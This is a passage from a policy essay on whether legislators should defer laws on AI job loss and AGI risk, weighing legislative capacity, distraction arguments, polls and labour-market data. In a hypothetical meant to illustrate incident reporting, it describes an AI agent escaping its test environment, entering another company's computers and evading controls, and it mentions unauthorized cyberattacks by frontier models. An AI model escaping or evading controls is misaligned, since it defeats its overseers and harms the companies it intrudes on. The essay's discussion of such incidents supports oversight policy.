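An early rule on jobs or AGI risk also has a cost that the two-period test didn't include: legislators who work on it have less time for deepfakes, fraud and chatbots. Call this cost k. It is the chance, q, that the new bill makes a bill on present harms fail, multiplied by V, the harm that the lost bill would have prevented. If a later rule would take up just as much time, deferral is better when:

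(1−p)(c+k) > p[(a−a′)H + D]

For the reporting duty in the earlier table, c is 1, p is 20 percent and the expected loss from acting late is 3. Suppose V is 20. If q is 5 percent, then k is 1 and waiting saves 1.6, which is less than 3, so the legislature should still act now. If q is 25 percent, then k is 5 and waiting saves 4.8, so the legislature should take up the deepfake bill first to avoid crowding it out with the reporting duty, even though the duty's c is low.

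So the premise that capacity is scarce is a claim about q. People have argued about this claim since 2023, mostly without evidence. Grunewald (2023) criticized both sides for this in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*.

### What a legislature runs short of

Floor time is the hours in which a whole chamber can debate and vote. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects, as it did with the Take It Down Act. If one senator objects, the majority leader may have to file a motion to end debate, wait two days for the vote, and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. The leader may have to do this once to bring up the bill and again to pass it. A popular child-safety bill therefore takes very little floor time, while a disputed bill on frontier models could take more than a week.

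Leaders can save time by attaching a provision to a bill that has to pass anyway. In 2024, Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs used the annual defence bill for a proposal to keep a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

Committee jurisdiction affects which bills compete with each other. Bills on layoffs mostly go to the labour committees, which have little to do with deepfakes. Bills on frontier models are more likely to go to the commerce committees, which also handle much of the legislation on children's safety online. Crowding out is therefore more plausible for AGI risk than for job displacement, at least until the bills reach the floor. A special AI panel of the kind some incoming chairs oppose would gather expertise in one place, but it could also make every AI bill compete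 for the same panel's time.

A lack of expertise probably limits Congress most. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few members have a technical background. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, told Roll Call in 2024 that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on how to stop AI systems from helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

But legislators can reuse expertise, unlike time. The political scientist Adam Zelizer gave briefings to about 75 members of a Southern state legislature in an experiment on how information changes lawmakers' positions. According to a discussion of the work for the Niskanen Center, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a few well-briefed members can improve the decisions of many others. Lau and colleagues report that the House now has an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two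 dozen members, which plans to help write bills and assess AI incidents. A member who learns there how developers test a frontier model will also understand chatbots better.

Voters can become more worried about deepfakes and AGI at the same time, but a committee that spends an hour amending one bill has an hour less for others. Evidence about voters' worries therefore bears only indirectly on whether present and later harms compete for lawmakers' attention.

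### The distraction argument

The argument that talk of AGI harms people today has three steps:

1. Warnings about AGI attract the press and the public.
2. Politicians respond with hearings and bills about future systems.
3. Bills on present harms get less time, and fewer of them become law.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, stated the third step explicitly in October 2023, objecting that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute likewise thought that fear of future harms could distract Congress from what it could do immediately. The 2023 essay on urgency, by Blake Richards and three co-authors, argued that this happens because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

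That mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't establish which issues would lose attention. Discussion of AGI could draw legislators' attention away from tax policy, or it could make them more interested in AI generally and so help the deepfake bill.

### The experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on ordinary people in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, but all participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

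Participants in three treatment groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

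The table shows the effects of the catastrophic headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably look significant by chance, so the adjusted p-values account for that number. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1, five-point | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
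| | 3, five-point | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1, five-point | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3, five-point | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2, ten-point | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2, ten-point | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.11 | 0.67 |

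The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, on most measures, no less worried about present harms. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which is larger than any other effect in the table and narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger, didn't reproduce the drop. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95 percent range for Study 3's result at about −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely.

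In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Hoes and Gilardi counted job losses among the immediate harms, so their result doesn't show whether worry about jobs displaces worry about deepfakes. Their participants apparently did not regard job loss as a problem for later.

These are careful experiments, but they can't settle what happens in a legislature. The participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas a senator hears about AGI for years from donors, staff and company executives. The main results also rest on ratings, and a participant can give every harm a ten, while a senator has to put some bills ahead of others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts the result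 for individuals but describes agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

### What happens among legislators

In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by link clicks and by webinar registration and attendance. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Emails that presented AI as an ethical problem did as well as those that presented it as an economic contest.

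This gives some support to the second step of the distraction argument, because warnings about AGI make vivid stories. It provides little evidence about the third, since an office can click a link without giving up anything else. Neither experiment measured q, which would require briefing randomly chosen offices on AGI risk and then counting how much those offices did on deepfakes and fraud.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI. The second premise is that these effects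 distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found most of the links weak. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks. On the fourth effect, which matters most here, they pointed out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

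Swoboda and colleagues made a good case that politicians had not abandoned present harms. But even a vetoed bill takes up hearings and staff time, and they didn't estimate what legislators would otherwise have done with that time. They also conceded that some trade-offs are real. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from neutral observers.

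Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg claimed in *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI* (The Hill, 2023) that funders of existential-risk research were drawing money away from groups concerned with AI ethics. The grants that Grunewald collected are evidence against this. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Ten foundations then announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk camp, called each piece of this evidence weak. He did find some sign of crowding out at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk.

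Congress's record fits poorly with the argument that AGI risk distracts lawmakers from present harms. The Senate's bipartisan road map on AI came out in 2024, a year after the warnings about extinction, and Roll Call found only one mention of existential risk in the road map and its associated material. Proposals to control advanced models did not pass, and the main federal statute that followed dealt with intimate images. If anything, present harms crowded out AGI risk. Bell and Rotenberg suspected that quarrels between the two camps did a different kind of damage by giving Congress conflicting advice and an excuse to pass nothing. That is possible, but Congress is slow on many subjects. Senator Mitt Romney, who wanted a law on extreme risks, explained the delay to Roll Call by saying "we move as slow as molasses".

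Many African governments have less regulatory capacity than the United States, which makes them a relevant comparison. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 official speeches and statements, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the African Union. The discussion of risk in these documents was mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs, with little about the concentration of power or increasingly capable frontier systems.

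Scarce capacity may explain some of this, but Iluobe and Selvan thought it wasn't the whole explanation, since technology companies also influence what governments prioritize. Most of these countries have no frontier developers to regulate, so neglecting AGI risk may be sensible for them, though it wouldn't be for Congress.

The evidence suggests that q has been low for bills on AGI risk, mainly because few of them advanced far enough to take up lawmakers' time. It could rise in 2027 if a serious bill on frontier AI reaches the Senate floor.

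### When AGI becomes a reason to neglect workers

Talk of AGI can also weaken protections without taking up lawmakers' time. Luka (2025), in *Weaponizing AGI*, argued that employers and politicians use the prospect of AGI to present layoffs as inevitable progress and to delay rules on harms that workers already suffer, such as workplace surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and automated firing. States passed most of the laws against these harms, so the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have put many of those laws at risk.

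One of Luka's examples is a federal official who described a shrinking workforce as a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". Another is the head of Salesforce, who said the company had stopped hiring engineers because AI agents could work with the existing staff. Both men were talking about ordinary automation, which doesn't require AGI. By her own account, the moratorium's supporters mostly emphasised innovation. Luka showed that claims about AI can serve as cover for decisions made for other reasons, but she didn't show that AGI in particular caused the neglect.

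The worry still matters for deciding what Congress should postpone. If Congress postponed "AI and jobs" as a single subject, it would also postpone action on surveillance and automated firing, which are urgent harms. Luka wanted policy on the future of work to follow present evidence, and she valued state laws partly because they produce such evidence. Her argument is compatible with postponing a robot tax, but it gives no reason to postpone a rule against firing people by algorithm.

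### Rules that serve both kinds of harm

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argued that legislators don't have to choose between addressing present and later harms. Their main example is red teaming, because the same tests that reveal whether a model produces abusive content can also reveal how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Liability for injuries encourages companies to test more carefully in general. Once a law on present harms exists, amending it to address a new threat is easier than starting again. People who care little about privacy or discrimination may also support regulation because they fear a catastrophe.

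*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that damage from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, and that reducing this damage would therefore also help protect against those risks. The paper describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how strong the effects would be.

Incident reporting is probably the clearest case of a rule with two uses. Suppose a statute requires AI companies to tell a federal agency within 15 days when:

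- someone dies or suffers serious injury in connection with an AI system;
- a system gets around a restriction that its developer or operator set;
- an outsider steals a model or defeats its main safeguards.

If a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager advice on self-harm and the teenager is badly hurt, the company has to report the model version, the safeguard that failed and the relevant part of the conversation. The agency compares this with reports from other companies. If it finds that safeguards often fail late in long conversations, it can warn the industry or ask Congress for a standard.

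Later, an AI agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's computers. Nobody is injured, but the second condition applies, so the developer files the same form with the same agency, describing what the agent did, which controls it evaded and how long it took anyone to notice. After a few years, the agency has a record of how often such escapes happen and whether they are becoming more serious. The unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models show that developers would have such incidents to report.

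Both uses share one bill, one set of hearings and one group of specialists, so the second adds little to k.

The wording matters, however, because with only the first condition, the agency would not learn about an escape that harmed no one, and a law limited to catastrophic risks would not cover the teenager's case. Companies will also interpret any definition narrowly, which is a reason to protect employees who report what their employer has not. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 that the company's agreements restricted staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, as Swoboda and colleagues recount. Such protection would be equally useful for employees reporting a dangerous chatbot or a stolen model.

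Audits can also serve both purposes, though Myers West was sceptical of them. She expected the auditors to be underfunded outsiders trying to police companies worth many billions, and preferred direct limits such as local bans on facial recognition. An agency with its own technical staff would partly address her concern about auditors.

The reply that this is a false choice is much weaker for job displacement. Tokson and colleagues warned that AI might displace huge numbers of workers and that existing institutions would serve them badly. But red teaming, liability and corporate governance rules do nothing for an accountant whose employer stops hiring, because no safeguard has failed and there is no incident to report. A law on displacement needs separate provisions and usually a separate agency. Jobs and deepfakes mostly belong to different committees, which is a better reason to think they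 needn't compete.

### Where the aims conflict

Licensing is a reason to think that addressing one kind of AI risk could get in the way of addressing another, though Tokson and colleagues saw "little reason" to expect such conflicts. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced models register with a federal agency, which could audit the models and grant or refuse a licence. This could stop a dangerous model before release, but it could also protect the largest companies from competitors. A hypothetical $5 million licence would add half a percent to the cost of a billion-dollar project and 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one.

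The DAIR authors regard the concentration of power in a few companies as a present harm, so a licence that reduced AGI risk could make that harm worse. IBM told Congress to avoid licensing, rely on liability and favour open-source development, in which outsiders can inspect how a model works. IBM had a commercial interest in that answer, but the conflict between reducing AGI risk and limiting corporate power doesn't depend on IBM's motives. Tokson and colleagues considered open-source development hard to regulate, and counted it as an advantage that some laws on present harms might deter it. Anyone who sees open models as a check on the largest companies would consider that effect a disadvantage.

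Limiting rules to models above a threshold can reduce the conflict. In 2024, Romney and three other senators proposed safeguards for "only the very largest and most advanced models", which would have exempted small developers. But a threshold wouldn't help a small company that wants to build on a large company's open model if the rules discourage the large company from releasing it.

Disclosure can cause similar trouble. People worried about misuse may want to keep secret some of the technical information that the DAIR authors wanted companies to disclose. Legislators could compromise by letting only regulators and approved researchers see it, but the public would then have to trust those regulators and researchers.

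Developers may also have to choose where to spend effort. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which could be a priority for reducing present harms but do little to reduce existential risk, depending on how one thinks that risk arises.

The most immediate conflict is over votes. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. A stricter bill could lose the Republican support that any AI law will need in the Senate, and any child-safety provisions Democrats attached to it could fail too. This is a good reason to keep a popular bill on present harms separate from a disputed one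 on frontier models, but not to abandon the disputed bill.

### What voters asked for in 2026

Polling from September gives little support to the idea that the public wants lawmakers to leave job loss and AGI risk for later. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent held that view, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent said it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing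 too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 adults from the same month. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Many also worried about jobs. Respondents generally preferred to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to stay ahead of China.

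These ratings have the same weakness as the experiments, because respondents could call everything very important, and many did. Wording also affects how people respond. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and concluded that people respond less to extinction than to nearby harms such as damage to mental health and, again, job loss. Two of the researchers belong to the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in finding messages that mobilise the public.

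The November exit polls ranked voters' concerns, but not present AI harms against later ones. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reported that 23 percent of voters in NBC's poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Nearly nine in ten gave the cost of living one of those two ratings, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. CBS News (2026) found that when voters picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last in his own post-election survey, with 1 percent naming it as what drove their vote.

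The 56 percent and the 1 percent are compatible, because an issue can matter to most voters and still decide the vote of very few. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

Opposition to data centres is a poor guide to which AI harms worry people most. Voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but largely for local reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 28 percent of respondents cited the environment to explain their views on data centres, 15 percent cited their quality of life and 10 percent cited utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

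Respondents to these polls were not asked to choose between bills on deepfakes, job loss and human control of AI. A legislator can truthfully say that voters want action on the last two, but doesn't know which of the three bills voters would pass first.

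## What labour data show about AI and jobs, and how late they show it

Some job displacement from AI may already have happened, although the case for postponing laws on it assumes that most is still to come. In *AI Will Displace American Workers*, Frazier (2024) called job risk "not a future concern" and pointed to video-game companies, which had laid off more than 10,000 people in 2023 and another 11,000 by about mid-2024. He blamed AI for some of these layoffs, but conceded that even the best investigative journalists couldn't work out how many. Economists now have much better data but still disagree about the cause.

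### The gap among young workers

The best-known figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

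Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people employed in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, so the shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19 percent. This figure measures the gap between the two sets of jobs and doesn't mean that AI put 19 percent of young people out of work.

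The gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025. Nothing comparable has happened to older workers in the same occupations. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that AI had not caused widespread job loss, and noted that the Yale Budget Lab's 2025 tracking had found the same.

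The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the gap. Displacement may well have begun, since it includes lost hiring.

But the 19 percent shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 points among young workers in the ADP data, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, but show gaps in opposite directions for education, health and public administration. ADP's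 clients tend to be large firms, and some young people may have found work at small ones. However, L. C. Tucker of the Census Bureau found a raw pattern by age and industry in government administrative records that was similar to the one in the ADP data.

### What "exposure" measures

Most of these studies depend on a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use one from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. In that rating, a task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts as half if the model would need extra software to do so. If four of a job's ten tasks meet the first condition and another four meet the second, the job scores 4 + 2 out of 10, or 0.6.

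A high score can mean that an employer needs fewer people, or that the same people get more done and the firm takes on more clients. The score doesn't measure whether the employer uses AI at all.

Records of actual use help with part of this problem. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people use its model Claude for, and classifies each use as automating human work or assisting it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percent more for each standard deviation increase in automating use, while assisting use had no clear association with employment. Among workers over 40, assisting use was associated with slightly faster job growth. This is perhaps the best evidence that AI contributes to the gap, although the usage data cover only one company's product.

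Figures on AI adoption are hard to compare. When a Census Bureau survey first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7 percent of American firms reported using it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Worker surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put use close to 50 percent by 2025. Besides covering different years, the first figure counts firms and the second counts workers. A shop with five employees and a bank with fifty thousand each count as one firm, and people use chatbots at work without their employer reporting it. Researchers would most like to match each firm's use of AI to its hiring, but the ADP records don't allow this because the firms in them are anonymous.

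### Remote work, interest rates and education

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. A new employee who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so experienced recruits become more attractive. Remote work and AI also spread through mostly the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both and janitors near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Anyone who measures only AI exposure may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

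Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires, built from résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations whose exposure to AI or remote work differed by two standard deviations. Taken alone, high AI exposure predicted that the junior share of new hires would fall by around 5 percentage points by 2025, and high exposure to remote work predicted about the same. When they included both in one calculation, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until it was indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors.

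The economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent negative effects in AI-exposed occupations, in a working paper described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). The New York Fed found that AI didn't explain rising unemployment among younger graduates, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026).

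Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the payroll data to test remote work and two other explanations. The table shows how far employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are rough calculations from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95 percent range |
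|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

The remote-work measure here is Lambert and Schindler's own, so the disagreement probably comes from the employment data. Lambert and Schindler used résumés and job advertisements, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, though neither definition is obviously wrong. Lambert and Schindler went by position and work history, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues went by age.

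Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed the decline on interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The table gives that explanation little support, because construction and other work sensitive to interest rates mostly has low exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

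Adjusting for education makes the largest difference and is the hardest adjustment to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the gap of 9 points would be more accurate. But language models are especially good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why employers want fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

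The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work is the cause. Employ America likewise observes that graduates' prospects were worsening, relative to other workers', long before many firms used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that occupations exposed to AI were already losing ground. These occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic boom, and by November 2022 they had lost that gain. A return to normal can explain that decline, but not the further 17 points or so they lost afterwards. Still, in a February follow-up, the same Stanford team acknowledged that the meaningful effects of AI might have started as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

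A general shortage of openings also contributes to young people's difficulty finding work. *Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with ties to labour unions, reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees do less AI-exposed work. EPI argues that slow hiring across the economy hurts people who don't yet have a job. Slow hiring can explain why the young suffer more than the old, but it explains less well why young people in automatable jobs suffer more than other young people.

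AI, remote work and a weak hiring market probably all contributed, but nobody has measured well how much each did. Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, list recent studies that found declines among young workers in Sweden and a small, statistically uncertain association in Germany. Across 110 economies, advertisements for exposed occupations fell, but the decline was not clearly worse for juniors.

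### Employment, unemployment and what employers say

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers counted different things. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. That can be true even if the ADP gap is entirely due to AI. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is employed. One who stops looking for work and goes back to college isn't in the labour force, so she isn't counted in the unemployment rate.

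*The Capability Transfer* (2026), a review of how AI is changing work, cites New York Fed figures for recent graduates in the second quarter of 2026. It reports that 5.6 percent were unemployed and 42 percent were underemployed, meaning that they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Many graduates took such jobs before ChatGPT existed, so the 42 percent doesn't measure AI's effect. But it suggests that the unemployment rate is the wrong measure of whether AI is moving more graduates into these jobs.

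Employer surveys do not settle whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. In a spring 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, just over a quarter of employers said that AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do, according to the association's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market*. That may or may not mean they will hire fewer people. Hiring plans also change. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the median plan for hiring the class of 2026 went from a cut of 2.4 percent in the autumn survey to an increase of 5.6 percent in the spring.

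Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. Among large firms in the information economy, 43 percent expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years. Managers also expected to hire fewer experienced people, though the effect was smaller. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected further falls, 42 percent thought AI would reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 percent of firms with steadier or mixed results. Struggling firms may be keener to automate, or their managers may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which was Luka's complaint about American employers.

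The survey also included an experiment in which Rost and Stephany randomly assigned some managers to imagine needing more people for standardised tasks, and others to imagine needing them for tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The situation was hypothetical, but the result fits the American finding that young workers fare worst where people use AI to automate.

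### How large a loss must be to move the national rate

In a hypothetical labour force of 1,000 people, 80 are aged 22 to 25, and 46 of those 80 would normally work in exposed jobs, about the share in the ADP data. A 19 percent shortfall in those jobs would mean nearly nine fewer jobs. If everyone who would have held them became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher, but most would probably take other work or stay in education.

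| Affected people who become unemployed | Rise in the national rate from a 19 percent shortfall | Shortfall needed to raise the national rate by half a point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 points | 11 percent |
| Half | 0.4 points | 22 percent |
| A quarter | 0.2 points | 43 percent |

The 0.2 points in the bottom row, spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, come to about 0.06 points a year. In the official survey, a monthly change of less than about 0.2 points is too small to distinguish reliably from chance, and recessions, immigration and interest rates move the rate by much more than that over a few years. A legislature that waited for AI to add half a point to national unemployment might not act until more than two fifths of young people's AI-exposed jobs had gone.

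The calculation leaves out older workers, who make up most of the labour force. If losses spread to them, the national rate would respond much faster.

### From a firm's decision to a finding that economists accept

Detection takes time even when the right statistic exists. The example below follows one invented accounting firm through the American system.

1. In January 2027, the firm decides to take on 14 graduates in September instead of its usual 20, because software now drafts routine accounts. Nobody loses a job, so nobody files a claim for unemployment benefits and the firm has no layoff to announce.
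2. In spring, it advertises fewer positions. Researchers can count advertisements within weeks, but AI seems to have made the counts less reliable, because it encourages employers to post jobs that they are less serious about filling.
3. In September, six people are missing from the payroll. Researchers with ADP's records could see this by about November, since in August 2026 they published data through June. The government's monthly count of jobs is quicker, but it doesn't record workers' ages or occupations. Its monthly household survey records both, but reaches too few young people in each occupation to give a precise answer.
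4. In autumn 2028, the Census Bureau publishes its American Community Survey for 2027. Interviews for the survey run all year, so only those from September to December can reflect the missing graduates. The first full year of data arrives in autumn 2029.
5. Statisticians may then revise their methods. For the 2024 survey, the bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affected the weight that each respondent received. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without the weights, the gap among young workers more than doubled, from 2.2 to 4.7 points.
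6. Economists argue about the cause. The Stanford team published its first version in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler's paper followed in May 2026, and by late November Rost and Stephany still described the question as unresolved.

In this example, the first sign appears in private records about ten months after the firm's decision. A full year of detailed government data becomes available more than two and a half years after the decision, and agreement on the cause takes longer. Some sources are faster than the American Community Survey. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), published in November, uses government figures on jobs gained and lost at individual workplaces through the first quarter of 2026, a delay of about eight months. It found no relationship between AI exposure and either gains or losses.

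Esposito and Zhang also describe an opposite delay. Official payroll statistics record job cuts at existing firms fairly promptly but new kinds of work late. Someone who starts a company with AI's help may work alone for a year before hiring anyone, and the statistics record no jobs there until then. When computers spread between 1982 and 1998, new firms added about 2.8 million jobs a year while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million, so a legislator who watched only existing firms would have thought computers were destroying work. By 1998, firms that had started hiring in 1978 or later held 42 percent of payroll jobs.

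In their model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, while the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent, and that loss disappears after about seven years. Their finding for early 2026 fits the gradual case, but they acknowledge that it would also fit if AI had no effect on payrolls. They both work at micro1, an AI company with an interest in the more optimistic reading. However, the historical figures come from the Census Bureau, and the general point about late-arriving jobs is sound.

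### What each side infers from the same data

People who want to postpone laws on job loss can point to the absence of widespread displacement. Lambert and Schindler see reason for optimism if remote work caused the decline in early-career hiring, because employers can learn to train and supervise people at a distance, whereas more dramatic remedies would be necessary if AI were the main cause. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* describes the challenge as "much more manageable" and calls for detailed data on workplace AI before anything else.

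If remote work is the main reason that firms hire fewer graduates, a tax on automation would impose its full cost and bring back few of those jobs. This is a good argument against such a tax, or any other expensive rule aimed at AI. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank thinks the evidence isn't yet enough to attribute the decline to AI or to remote work specifically.

But this doesn't mean lawmakers will have time to respond once the evidence is clear. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring, and they say they haven't ruled out large effects of AI on the labour market. The payroll figures end in June 2026. Although "no widespread displacement" fairly describes the economy up to then, it is a poor guide to what more capable systems will do in 2028. In the two-period test, slow detection raises D, the damage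 done during the wait, and the dispute over causes lowers r, the chance that waiting settles the question.

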